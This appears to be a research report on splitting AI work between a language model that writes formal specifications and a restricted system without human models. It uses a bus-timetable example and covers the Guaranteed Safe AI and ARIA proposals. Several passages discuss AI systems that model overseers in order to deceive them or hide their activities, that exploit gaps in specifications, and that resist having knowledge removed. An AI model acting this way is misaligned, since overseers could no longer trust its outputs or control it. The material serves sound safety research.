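# Using human-modeling AI assistants to write specifications for restricted AI systems

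## Why some researchers would keep models of people out of an advanced AI

Some researchers would build the most powerful AI systems without any knowledge of human psychology or preferences, whereas much research on making advanced AI safe starts from the idea that the AI should learn what people want. They would give such a system only tasks that come with an exact statement of what counts as success, so that it never has to guess what anyone wants. A language model could write that statement, since language models already turn plain English into program code. In this arrangement, the *specification writer* is the language model that turns a person's request into an exact task, and the *restricted system* is the powerful AI that solves the task and that its builders keep free of any human model.

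A *human model* is any part of an AI system that represents or predicts human preferences, judgments, thinking or behavior. One example is a neural network that takes a description of an outcome and predicts whether a person would approve of it.

A *formal specification* states in a mathematical or programming language what counts as an acceptable result, precisely enough for a machine to check. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program to "remove duplicates" from a list of integers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which leaves out the repeated number entirely. Two lines of code are enough to specify the second meaning. They require that every number in the result occur exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the input appear in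 the result.

A *verifier* is a program that checks whether a result satisfies a formal specification. In the example, it would accept 1, 3, 4 and reject 1, 2, 3, 4. Verifiers differ in strength. Lahiri explains that tests cover finitely many inputs, while a proof covers all possible ones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems that carry a quantitative guarantee of safety, combines a verifier with a safety specification and a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings behave. The guarantee holds only relative to the specification and the world model, so a verifier given a mistaken specification will certify the wrong thing.

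### The risks of modeling people

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued against human models in *Thoughts on Human Models*, a post from early 2019. Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. They observed that nearly all the practical engineering work on AGI safety had human modeling built in, and they asked for more work that did not use it. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) describes proposals that had shaped the field in the years before the post. In one, the AI begins unsure of its goal and learns it from a person who knows it. In another, AI systems learn from human experts who have AI helpers.

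Their argument depends on the difference between people's actual preferences, which are what they want upon reflection, and the procedures they use to evaluate those preferences, such as approving a plan because it looks good in the time available. A human model captures the procedures, so an AI that optimizes hard against it may find results that people approve of but do not want. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

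Kumar and Garrabrant's main worry is that human models make audits less reliable. Suppose engineers have built an AGI and want it to design the mass transit system of a new city. They run it in isolation on invented city data, then on more outlandish invented data, and each time the designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The engineers must then decide whether to run it on the real city and build the result. If the AGI has no human model, a design that looks good is fair evidence of a good design, because the system had information about transit but not about what impresses engineers. If it does have a human model, the design may look good because the system used that model to predict what would impress them.

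Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter. In a hypothetical example, half of the candidate designs are good, and a good design always looks good. If a bad design fools the engineers one time in ten, about 91 percent of the designs that look good are good. If the system learns what engineers find convincing, so that bad designs fool them eight times in ten, the figure drops to about 56 percent, though the engineers see nothing different. An *independent audit* is a check by people of a result produced without knowledge of how those people judge. The same reasoning applies to a specification that people must read and approve.

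Leaving out the human model does not make the audit fully independent. Engineers who spot a flawed design will debug the system and try again. Over many rounds, this favors designs whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges, where optimization toward approval happens far more often.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, published later in 2019, shows that people can approve of work that lacks the intended quality. The researchers trained a language model to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, using a reward model that predicted which summaries human labelers would prefer. The labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84 percent of the news articles and 96 percent of the Reddit posts. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, which the researchers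 attributed to a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what the labelers checked. The experiment gives the audit argument only mild support, because a simple rule that returns the first three sentences of the text, with no human model, beat the human-written summaries at similar rates (89 and 97 percent). Part of the problem was how the labelers judged the summaries, and leaving out the human model would not have fixed that.

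The other large worry is bugs. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that the first AGI may differ from its intended design because its builders make coding errors or misunderstand what they are doing, so they want systems that differ slightly from that design to be safe too. They describe three ways a human model makes a faulty system worse.

One reason is that values might be encoded wrongly. A system meant to solve a bounded task may, because of some mistake, pursue an objective without limit, and then it is better for the objective to concern puzzles than human preferences. These researchers give the toy example of a wrong sign in front of the objective. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports a real case. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and a penalty term that kept the output close to natural language. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced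 gibberish, but with both signs flipped, the model wrote natural language optimized for the worst possible rating. The labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The team training it was asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The damage was trivial, but a single bug had made the model use what it learned from the labelers' ratings to produce the text people least wanted.

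Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, recommends that an early AGI hold no full description of human values. Let V be a function that scores every possible state of the world by true human values. An AI that maximizes V is very close in design to one that maximizes −V, which would seek out what people regard as worse than death. Designers might add a decoy term, W, that names some harmless event as the worst thing possible, so that an AI with a flipped sign would pursue that event instead. But a capable AI would see that only the presence of W makes the event likely, and would remove W from its successor. One reader of the entry comments that value is comparative, so it is hard to see how a system could learn what people like without learning what they dislike. This is a fair objection to teaching an AI only part of human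 values, but it doesn't apply to a system with no model of people.

Modeling human values can also expose an AI to threats. If an AI accurately represents human values and cares about satisfying them, an outside party can gain by threatening those values, and the AI's own scoring of outcomes identifies the most effective threat. This is a security failure that can occur even if the AI has the right values.

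Another concern is manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of its overseers can much more easily hide its activities, find loopholes they have missed and deceive them outright. Kumar and Garrabrant call human modeling very close to human manipulation in "design space", meaning that a small change turns one into the other. By 2021 Garrabrant had restated this, saying in the conversation that Bensinger published that what matters is how hard the two are for an observer to tell apart. He guesses that with twenty years of work, people might learn to distinguish an AI that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about humans. But he sees no hope of distinguishing an AI that models humans for legitimate purposes from one that models them in order to manipulate them. Overseers might therefore be able to detect violations of a ban on all human modeling.

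Two further risks arise if a good enough model of a person resembles a person. A detailed simulation might share whatever makes humans matter morally, such as the capacity to suffer. If so, a system that ran and discarded such simulations would be mistreating them, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". Humans are also agents, meaning that they pursue goals by choosing actions for their consequences, and a search for good predictors of agents may find a predictor that is itself an agent with its own goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modeling makes such unexpected agents only slightly more likely.

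Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a close relative of the restricted system, an AI that is not allowed to model minds in more detail than an approved class of models permits. Such an AI could still be extremely good with material objects and technology. According to the entry, it would be difficult to build, because the builders may need a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is modeling a human, including when it models something that humans have partly shaped. A commenter on the entry doubts that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety, and thinks that an AI that is safe only until it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it that will cause trouble anyway.

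Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher and Garrabrant's partner in the 2021 conversation, objects on different grounds. People can oversee an AI by judging only its results, or they can also judge the reasoning behind them. Judging the reasoning too could add a good deal of safety, but this feedback contains a lot of information about the people who give it, and the AI is likely to pick that information up. A strict ban on human models would therefore rule out a promising kind of oversight. In the summary in Bensinger's post, Shah also thinks it much less likely that any path to success involves very little human modeling, though he would still steer AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider their own arguments decisive and accepted that other considerations might favor human models despite the risks.

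### The price of leaving people out

They also admit that leaving out human models has a drawback. An AI with a human model can fill in what a request leaves out, because it can predict what the person would and would not accept. Faced with "remove duplicates", a human programmer draws on knowledge of the field and asks the user, as Lahiri notes, but a restricted system can only satisfy the text it is given. Even careful text leaves things out. The two conditions given earlier settle what happens to the 2, but they don't fix the order of the result or how often a number may appear in it, so the answer 4, 3, 1, 1 satisfies both. Kumar and Garrabrant say that explicit specifications in general usually omit something people care about, which is one reason researchers turned to systems that work out the task for themselves.

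Success at an exactly stated task also does not guarantee a useful result. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even if a restricted system could prove any theorem, or manufacture objects with atomic precision, someone would still have to use that ability to bring about a better future. Giving people access to it, they note, would not obviously do so. They add that human models may be the best way to achieve high performance on many tasks, and that even tasks that look neutral carry some information about the people who set them.

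These researchers therefore asked for a way to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that do not depend on human models. They required that this be done "either solely by humans or by systems that do not model humans". They could not see how such systems would do it, since turning a vague task into a correct specification seems to require knowing what people mean. That left people to write specifications by hand, a process prone to omissions.

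A language model that writes specifications breaks this condition. It learns from text that people wrote, and Kumar and Garrabrant name human-generated text and video as training data that makes human models likely to develop. Its knowledge of people is also the reason for using it, because without that knowledge it could not tell which of two readings of "remove duplicates" a user probably means.

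Kumar and Garrabrant treated human modeling as a single choice that designers should make early, between doing it very well and not doing it at all. Splitting the work between two systems combines the two options, because the restricted system doesn't model people but works from a specification written by a system that does. Under this arrangement, the dangers they listed might disappear, shrink because people and programs can inspect the specification, or merely move to the system that writes it. The arrangement's value depends on which of these happens, and that may differ between dangers.

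## Proposals to have language models write the specification

A person first states a request. The specification writer then asks questions and drafts a specification, which people and software check. The restricted system searches for a result that satisfies the specification, and a verifier tests that result.

Most of the proposals for these steps come from David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as davidad, and from researchers who have worked with him. His late-2022 proposal, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, sketches a system of separate AI services, some of which help people state their goals while others plan. He was later a lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and he was the founding director of a research program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body. ARIA's web page for the program, *Safeguarded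 AI*, gives its budget as £59 million. None of these works describes the whole arrangement. They either leave out the ban on human models in the system that does the searching or apply something like it only to mathematics.

### From a request to a draft

Suppose the manager of a city's buses types, "Plan the bus timetable so that nobody waits too long." This sentence goes into the specification writer, together with data on the stops, the driving times and the fleet. It leaves open how long is too long, and even whether the limit applies to every wait or to the average, so the specification writer asks. The manager answers that nobody should wait more than 15 minutes at any stop between 6:00 and 23:00, and that the city has 40 buses. What comes out is a draft with two conditions:

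- For every stop s and every time t from 6:00 to 23:00, a bus leaves s no earlier than t and no later than 15 minutes after t.
- At no time are more than 40 buses on the road.

The specification writer uses its human model to choose its questions. For example, it can guess that "nobody" refers to passengers and not to drivers, so it doesn't need to ask. In davidad's sketch, "elicitors" do this job. They are AI services that help people express what they want in a formal language.

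*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks approaches to specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked, from Level 0, no specification, to Level 7, a complete statement of everything people might want in every context. At Level 3, people write specifications by hand for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize. Level 4 uses learned predicates, which are neural networks that classify whether a human concept such as "harm" applies. At Level 5, AI writes the specification in separate parts and people audit every part. At Level 6, people write a comprehensive specification by hand, which takes a great deal of effort. The scale does not account for feasibility. Level 5 has the advantage there, because a manager who could not write the two bus conditions may still be able to check them.

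Some tasks hardly need a specification writer. The same paper, drawing on work by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023), gives the examples of machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens. A bus timetable is harder to specify, partly because it needs more than a safety specification. A timetable with no buses would satisfy a rule against harming passengers, so someone must also specify what counts as doing the task.

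The ARIA program's original thesis covers both. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, would have AI systems help people build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and then use it to define safety criteria and success at the task. His example of a safety specification limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. In simplified notation, with v standing for any person:

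P[ ∃v: Harmed(v, AI controller) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, do nothing) ] < 10⁻⁴

The probability ranges over everything uncertain, such as weather and traffic. The comparison holds these fixed, as if the same day happened twice, once with the AI in control and once without. Replacing "harmed" with "waits more than 15 minutes" and "do nothing" with "keep the current timetable" adapts the formula to buses. It then limits the chance that the new timetable causes a long wait for someone who would have been fine under the old one. It does not protect passengers who already wait too long.

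In a revised version of the thesis, Dalrymple describes the language model's role more directly. The program would fine-tune AI systems of roughly human ability to translate what people say into a formal language and back, and to help scientists and engineers describe the setting and the specification. He lists transport optimization as one possible application.

### Checking the draft

People and the software that helps them now review the draft and either approve it or send back corrections. The software is likely to include language models, which have their own models of humans. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, AI could suggest new specifications, criticize proposed ones, and generate cases where two candidate specifications differ.

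A manager who does not read formulas could judge such cases. Suppose a second candidate adds that the bus must have room for the waiting passengers. The software then constructs a timetable that the original draft accepts and the second candidate rejects. After a football match, a bus leaves the stadium every 15 minutes, but the first three are full. The manager only has to decide whether that would be acceptable.

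davidad would tune some elicitors to look for outcomes that satisfy everything people have asked for so far but that they would strongly disapprove of. An elicitor can only do that by predicting disapproval. His design therefore needs a human model to check specifications as well as to draft them.

In the comments on his post, davidad raises the objection that if people must judge the specification informally in the end, it may seem simpler to let them judge the timetable itself. He adds that people judge formal statements badly, even ones only a few hundred lines long. He answers that informal judgments are inconsistent, both between people and when one person judges equivalent cases. He would settle for a conservative specification that limits some of the worst outcomes, and compares it to the law, which has reduced harm by drawing explicit lines. He expects people to cope with long specifications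 through something like code review, in which programmers read each other's changes before accepting them. AI assistants could help, but he warns that reading a language model's output cannot replace understanding the specification, because the output is often untruthful.

### Searching for a timetable

The restricted system receives the approved specification, the driving times and the list of stops, but not the manager's sentence or the conversation about it. It has no human model, and it returns either a timetable or a proof that no timetable meets the specification. Suppose the city has ten separate loop routes and each loop takes an hour. A departure every 15 minutes then requires four buses per loop, or 40 in total. With 39 buses, the restricted system could prove the task impossible, and the manager would have to accept longer waits or buy another bus.

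Among these proposals, the closest match to the restricted system is an AI that knows only mathematics and computer science. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes it as a way to automate the expert labor that proofs about software require, without building an AI that is itself dangerous. The AI interacts only with a formal theorem prover and can only add facts to a library of formal results. It is trained on mathematics and computer science, including texts in ordinary language, so it would learn little about the world outside those fields. It would not learn to communicate with people beyond formalizing statements and reasoning about them. The paper argues that this limits its potential to seek power. Kumar and Garrabrant had other reasons for keeping a system from learning about people, but the same restriction would serve those reasons too, since a system trained this way would have little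 basis for predicting what impresses an engineer.

Such a system needs formal statements to work on, but much of mathematics exists only as prose. The paper's plan for supplying them comes from Christian Szegedy (2020), one of its co-authors. Language models extract statements and definitions from the literature and translate them into a formal language. This is an example of *autoformalization*, the automatic translation of a complete text into formal logic or code. A second model then tries to prove the translated statements. If a statement is proved and helps to prove other results as its informal original did, the translation is treated as correct and used to train the translator. The prover learns from its successful proofs, so the two models improve together. Before this loop can start, the translator needs some training, partly on human-checked translations and partly by translating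 statements into formal language and back and comparing the result with the original.

As in the bus example, one model turns human language into formal statements and another works on those statements. Under the plan, however, both are large language models that can look things up in a body of text. If developers built the prover from a general language model, it would have a human model whatever its job. Training it from scratch on mathematics and computer science texts would bring it much closer to the restricted system, though people wrote those texts too.

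The plan's test for a good translation does not work for requests either, because a request is neither true nor false. Published theorems are usually true, so proving the translated statement is some evidence that the translation is right. If the specification writer learned from whether the restricted system could satisfy its drafts, it would learn to prefer the draft that ignores full buses, because that draft is easier to satisfy.

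Davidad's design limits the information that the planner receives. The planner searches for policies that do well according to people's formal preferences, and its only source of information is a formal model of the world. How much it knows about people therefore depends on what that model contains.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* expects that world models will often have to include human behavior, and its self-driving car example calls for models of humans and of their preferences and objectives. In another example, a single AI "software engineer" works out specifications with the people concerned and also writes the software, so one system does both of the jobs that the arrangement in this report gives to separate systems. The paper therefore does not propose a general ban on human models.

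In the bus timetable example, once the manager decides that full buses matter, the restricted system needs a forecast of how many passengers may turn up at each stop. That forecast predicts human behavior, so it is a human model, though a modest one.

The paper describes a technique that could limit this knowledge. A world model can list possible behaviors without assigning probabilities to them, and the verifier can then require the result to satisfy the specification under every listed behavior. The city might assume that anywhere from 0 to 80 passengers arrive at a stop in any quarter of an hour, and require a timetable that copes with every number in that range. The restricted system would learn an upper limit on the size of crowds and not much else. The paper's own reason for suggesting the technique is that an accurate model of human behavior would probably be too complex for people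 to interpret. The technique can be expensive, because a timetable ready for 80 passengers at every stop all day needs far more buses than an ordinary day requires.

### Testing the result

The verifier checks whether the timetable meets the specification and reports the stop and time of any failure. It does not model humans. For the two bus conditions, it can be a short program that lists the departures from each stop, looks for gaps of more than 15 minutes, and counts the buses on the road.

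Claims about actual waits are harder to check, because buses get stuck in traffic. For claims of this kind, Dalrymple relies on proof certificates. A certificate is extra information that a system returns with its answer so that a program simple enough for people to verify by hand can confirm that the answer is correct. An opaque, untrusted AI can then find the answer, because the program would reject a faulty proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* likewise leaves open how developers produce the AI whose output the verifier tests. It also reports a suggestion by Tegmark and Omohundro to replace neural networks in deployed systems with conventional software that AI writes and a verifier checks.

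Neither proposal needs to keep human models out of the system that searches, because both rely on the checker. But the checker protects only what the specification covers. One commenter on davidad's post notes that anything able to find a suitable plan puts "adversarial pressure" on the formal statement that the plan must satisfy. A powerful search tends to find whatever the statement leaves out. A ban on human models might add some protection here. A restricted system could still find the timetable with the full buses at the stadium by chance, but it could not work out which omissions the manager is likely to overlook.

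### Changes in the ARIA program

The original ARIA plan separated its AI systems by ability and did not try to keep any of them ignorant of people. All of them would start from frontier models, the most capable general AI models available, and so would begin with models of humans. Dalrymple's diagram of the workflow limits the models that help people write specifications to roughly human level, but appears to let the system that acts in the world be far more capable than people. People would review every change to the specification, and the more capable system would be deployed only after the checker had accepted a proof about its behavior. In a later call for funding applications, ARIA asked for interfaces through which AI assistants could help people write and review safety specifications.

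ARIA had also planned to fund a dedicated team to develop specialized AI systems for this workflow. It dropped that plan in 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from that November, Dalrymple said each recent frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the program needed would soon arrive without its help. ARIA chose instead to extend the tools for writing and checking formal models, which frontier models could then use.

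This makes the program less likely to produce a restricted system. A specialized team could have tried to train a prover with little knowledge of people, though ARIA's plan did not require one. If general frontier models both write the specification and search for the result, both steps use systems that model humans.

In May 2026 the program's new director, Nora Ammann, reported in *Safeguarded AI*, a second version of the thesis, that ARIA had moved the £18 million meant for fine-tuning into these tools. She argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must understand and audit these most carefully. She wants authoring tools that let people and AI move between informal intentions and formal text, and elicitation tools that help people articulate goals that are tacit, incomplete or divided among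 several parties. She also wants auditing tools that identify edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Language models that do this work would need to predict what people mean and what they would object to, so the new plan gives human models a larger role in writing specifications.

Ammann also asks whose preferences a specification should reflect. Dalrymple had warned in the original thesis that a method for making AI satisfy any specification is risky if the specification accounts for only some of the people it affects. The program therefore includes research on how groups can deliberate about acceptable risks and combine their preferences. In the bus example, passengers and drivers would help decide what counts as too long a wait.

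## How a request becomes a specification, and where knowledge of people enters

The bus manager gave the specification writer one sentence: "Plan the bus timetable so that nobody waits too long." A verifier needs a formula that accepts or rejects each possible timetable, and many different formulas fit that sentence. Choosing among them takes information the sentence does not contain. The specification writer needs a human model if it supplies that information itself by guessing what people usually mean.

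### Complete texts and incomplete requests

Lahiri distinguishes *intent formalization*, the automatic translation of an incomplete request into checkable specifications, from autoformalization. Autoformalization aims for full fidelity to a text whose meaning is already settled, such as a published theorem. A system that formalizes intent has to produce something more definite than its source, because the finished program must handle cases that the request leaves open.

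*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues) surveys 81 papers on translating ordinary language into formal languages and proposes a general definition of autoformalization. A computer autoformalizes an expression when it translates the expression into a valid one in a formal language, with the same meaning according to a chosen criterion. The criterion is needed because formal languages usually cannot express everything that ordinary language can, so someone must decide which parts of the meaning the translation must preserve. A sentence may have several correct translations that differ in names or structure but are typically equivalent.

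The two translations of "remove duplicates" are not equivalent, since one accepts 1, 2, 3, 4 and the other accepts 1, 3, 4. A formula as vague as the request would accept both lists, and so would not settle which program the user wants. If R is the request and S is the specification the person would endorse, the conditional entropy H(S | R) measures the uncertainty about S that remains once R is known. Apart from differences in wording, it is close to zero for a complete request. It is larger for an incomplete one, and skill at translation cannot reduce it.

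A specification writer has to add information that the request leaves out, which would be a mistake in translation. In an example that Mensfelt and colleagues take from work on logical reasoning, a text states that all squares have four sides and that all four-sided things are shapes, and then asks whether all squares are shapes. A correct translation contains those two premises and the conclusion. Here E rules out properties that the text does not mention, so adding "all squares have equal sides" would be wrong, even though it is true. The manager's sentence does not mention passengers, but a useful specification has to include them.

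### Counting what the bus request leaves open

Suppose a draft timetable serves 100 passengers on a typical morning. Of these, 95 wait 4 minutes, and the other 5, at a stop on the edge of town, wait 60. Suppose also that the limit is 10 minutes, but the manager has not said whether it applies to the longest wait, the average wait, or the 95th percentile, which is the time within which at least 95 of the 100 passengers have boarded. The average wait is (95 × 4 + 5 × 60) / 100, or 6.8 minutes.

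| What the limit applies to | Value for this timetable | Result with a limit of 10 minutes | How many of the 100 could wait an hour if the rest wait 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest wait | 60 minutes | Fails | 0 |
| Average wait | 6.8 minutes | Passes | 10 |
| 95th percentile | 4 minutes | Passes | 5 |

A powerful search could exploit these differences. If the limit applies to the average, the five passengers on the edge of town could each wait 124 minutes. If it applies to the 95th percentile, their wait has no limit, so the restricted system could serve their stop once a day and use the bus elsewhere.

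The word "passenger" causes trouble too. Suppose the specification counts as a passenger anyone who boards a bus, and requires every passenger p to wait at most 10 minutes:

∀p: Boards(p) → Wait(p) ≤ 10

A timetable with no buses satisfies this formula because nobody boards, so no passenger waits more than 10 minutes. This is *vacuous satisfaction*, which means that a specification is met only because there is nothing for it to apply to. Counting only people who board can also make an ordinary timetable pass when it should fail. If the five people on the edge of town give up after half an hour and walk, they are not counted. Only the 95 who waited 4 minutes remain, so the timetable passes even when the limit applies to the longest wait. A specification can prevent both problems by counting everyone who comes to a stop hoping to ride and treating the wait of anyone who never gets a bus as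 unlimited.

The limit is also unspecified, and the manager might mean 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes. Three readings, two definitions of a passenger and four limits make 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 specifications. If all of them are equally likely, the gap between the request and the specification is log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half. The true gap is larger, because the request also doesn't specify the hours of service or whether a full bus counts. Each additional yes-or-no question of this kind doubles the number of specifications and adds one bit.

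In ordinary programming, nobody has to turn a request into a complete specification. Lahiri recommends starting with a few tests at the points where different language models would write different programs from the same request, and adding fuller specifications only where reliability requires them. This works partly because the language model that writes the code fills in the rest with sensible defaults. A restricted system has no such defaults, so the text it receives must include more of the missing information.

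### Where the missing bits come from

The manager can supply them by answering questions or judging examples. A test, meaning one input with its required output, is the lightest kind of formal specification on Lahiri's scale, and the timetable above can serve as one. Suppose all 100 people board. If the manager rejects the timetable, 10 of the 24 specifications remain: the eight that limit the longest wait and the two that require an average of at most 5 minutes. If the manager accepts it, the other 14 remain. On average, this verdict supplies 0.98 bits, close to the 1-bit maximum for a yes-or-no answer. Five well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify which of the 24 specifications the manager wants.

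A written convention can also supply them. A transport authority might publish a service standard that measures waits at the 95th percentile and counts everyone who comes to a stop. A specification writer who looks this up fills in about 2.6 of the 4.6 bits without knowing why the authority made those choices. Existing work can supply them too. Most software development changes a program that already exists, and Lahiri counts the program's current code and tests as part of what the user intends. The city's current timetable shows when buses run and which stops they serve, and the specification could require the new timetable to keep these unless the manager asks for a change. The writer can copy these details without a human model, but would need one to work out which of them people care about.

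Otherwise the specification writer has to guess. Most managers who say "nobody" probably care about the longest wait, and few would exclude people whom the buses leave behind. Suppose a human model gives an 80 percent chance that the limit applies to the longest wait and 10 percent to each alternative. It gives a 95 percent chance that everyone at a stop counts as a passenger, and chances of 10, 40, 40 and 10 percent to the four limits. In this made-up example, the human model reduces the uncertainty by about 1.7 bits, from 4.6 to 2.9. But even the most likely specification has a probability of only about 30 percent (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.4), so a writer that guessed everything would usually be wrong. If it asked which of the four limits to use and guessed the rest, it would be right 76 percent of the time.

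Such guesses are about what people in general mean. Asked to "remove duplicates", a typical language model returns code that keeps one copy of each number. Lahiri attributes such choices to statistical pattern-matching against training data that isn't grounded in what the particular user intends. The guess suits most users, but a user who wanted every copy of a repeated number removed, leaving 1, 3, 4, gets a program that looks right and does the wrong thing.

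Answers and conventions also contain knowledge of people, but people supply it, so the specification writer does not have to predict anything. Drawing up the list of 24, however, requires knowledge of people. There is no logical reason to choose the average over the 37th percentile, or passengers over drivers. The list is short because whoever made it knew what transport managers tend to care about. A language model can draw up such a list from its human model. Alternatively, experienced planners can write it once as a form with menus, and the software then only has to copy the manager's choices into a template.

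### From theorems to "do no harm"

How much a specification writer has to guess depends heavily on the task, and a mathematical problem leaves almost nothing to guess. Mensfelt and colleagues give the example of a problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is to prove that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. OpenAI's Codex, a language model for writing code, translated it for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. The translation introduces f as a function on the natural numbers, which start at zero in Isabelle. It then assumes that the equation holds for every n and sets a contradiction as the goal to prove.

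Every part of that formal statement corresponds to something in the problem. Over the real numbers, f(x) = x + 993.5 satisfies the equation and the claim is false, but the problem states that f takes and returns non-negative integers. The translator therefore only needs to know how mathematicians use words, not what the problem's author would like.

The gap is slightly larger for software that reads data in a fixed format. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which several AI agents translate the prose standards for internet protocols into a specialized formal language and revise their drafts using automatically generated tests. A compiler turns the finished specification into a provably correct parser, the part of a program that reads incoming data. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard formats, including the one that computers use to look up internet addresses. Engineers write such standards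 so that strangers can build programs that work together, so the standards already settle most of the questions a user would otherwise have to answer. Where a sentence is unclear, data from working programs can show which interpretation they use. The agents may well have human models, but they make little use of them in this task.

The bus timetable leaves a larger gap, though a manager with a good form could close much of it in a few minutes. Kumar and Garrabrant were more pessimistic about their own transit example in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They thought it was hard to specify such a task without modeling humans at all, because the system is for people to use. The planners who write the form or the service standard do have to know what bothers passengers, but the software that records their decisions may not need to.

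Nobody could write a comparable form for "do no harm". The safety formula in ARIA's original plan, for example, depends on a definition of "harmed". Suppose the definition used only 20 yes-or-no features of an event, such as whether the person consented and whether the injury will heal. It would have to classify each of the 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of these features. If the classifications followed no pattern, the definition would take about a million bits. A person who classified one combination every ten seconds would need about 121 days without a break.

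Because human judgments follow patterns, far fewer answers would be enough. But a system that uses those patterns to fill in the missing answers is predicting human judgment, so it has a human model. A learned predicate for "harm" puts such a model inside the specification. People could instead write some of the patterns down as rules, as criminal law does, and accept that the rules will miss some harms.

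### Shah and Garrabrant on how much the task decides

In a comment on Kumar and Garrabrant's post, Rohin Shah argued that the most useful AI systems will be those that obtain the most bits of information about what people want and interpret them correctly. An AI could have any of a vast number of goals, and each bit halves the number that remain. He added that an AI with a good idea of what people want already understands people very well, even if its human model is only implicit. Shah concluded that banning human models necessarily reduces performance a lot, and compared the Siri of that time with the far more perceptive assistant in the film *Her*. He allowed that tools working from formal specifications might be useful without modeling humans, but only up to a limit.

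Shah's inference from information about a goal to an understanding of people is more convincing when there is a lot of information. A restricted system that receives the rule "nobody who comes to a stop waits more than 10 minutes" has all 4.6 bits, but it could not use them to predict whether the manager would mind a full bus. A system that received a definition of harm with thousands of settled cases could predict a good deal about what people find objectionable, so Shah is probably right about goals of that kind.

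In the 2021 conversation that Bensinger published, Shah argued that human modeling comes in degrees, from 0 to 10 on an informal scale. He thought an AI's place on that scale depends mainly on its task and much less on where its feedback comes from. In written comments earlier that month, he had given the example of an AI that designs better transistors, which would mostly learn about transistors, or perhaps about how people think about them, even with a person in the loop. He put sales and marketing at the other end.

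Garrabrant answered that feedback on an AI's reasoning, the kind of oversight Shah wants to keep, brings in human information even when the task avoids it. Shah came to agree. He suggested that such feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he admitted making up, but would add only about 1 percent in a marketing system, which would already have so much. Garrabrant thought even a small addition might bring a system somewhat closer to manipulation.

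If Shah is right about tasks, the two systems need very different amounts of human modeling. The restricted system searches for a timetable, while the specification writer has to find out what a manager means, which is a question about a person even when the request is about buses. Garrabrant adds that a specification free of human information will not keep such information out of the restricted system if people also train it by commenting on its reasoning. To prevent this, developers would have to rely on the verifier's judgment of its results instead.

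Garrabrant argues for a strict ban on thinking about people because overseers would find it much easier to detect any such thinking than to tell legitimate thinking about people from manipulation. A restricted system could follow this ban, but a specification writer that guesses what managers mean could not.

Another of his suggestions, offered tentatively, points to a possible compromise. It concerns the scheme in which AI systems learn from human experts, who have AI helpers and break large problems into smaller ones. He thought this should work almost as well if well-intentioned aliens replaced the humans. For a social problem, the system would also need facts about people, but these could come through a separate channel. A specification writer might work the same way, with a translator that knows only languages and logic and looks up facts about people when it needs them.

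### Specification writers with little or no human model

The simplest translator of this kind uses hand-written grammar rules instead of learning from data. Mensfelt and colleagues trace the field back to early language programs, some from the 1960s and 1970s, that represented human language in formal logic. A program with hand-written rules could turn "every passenger waits at most 10 minutes" into one fixed formula without any knowledge of managers. But it would fail on a sentence outside its grammar, and symbolic systems in general are too inflexible to handle ordinary language.

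Large language models now do much of this work because they have that flexibility, but they learn it from text that people wrote. Specializing a model in mathematics or code does not by itself remove the information about people that it learned from such text. Codex, which translated the Olympiad problem, began as a general language model that OpenAI trained further on public code.

Further training is also an unreliable way to remove knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that at most a few hundred steps of additional training can consistently defeat existing methods of making a model resist such tampering. So a general language model trained to act ignorant of people would probably still have a human model.

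These researchers tried removing the knowledge from the training data instead. They targeted biology that could help someone develop biological weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. Their strong filter deleted all flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main training set. A weaker filter did the same for the main training set, but in the final phase of training it used a small classifier to reinstate harmless documents. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered data and one on everything.

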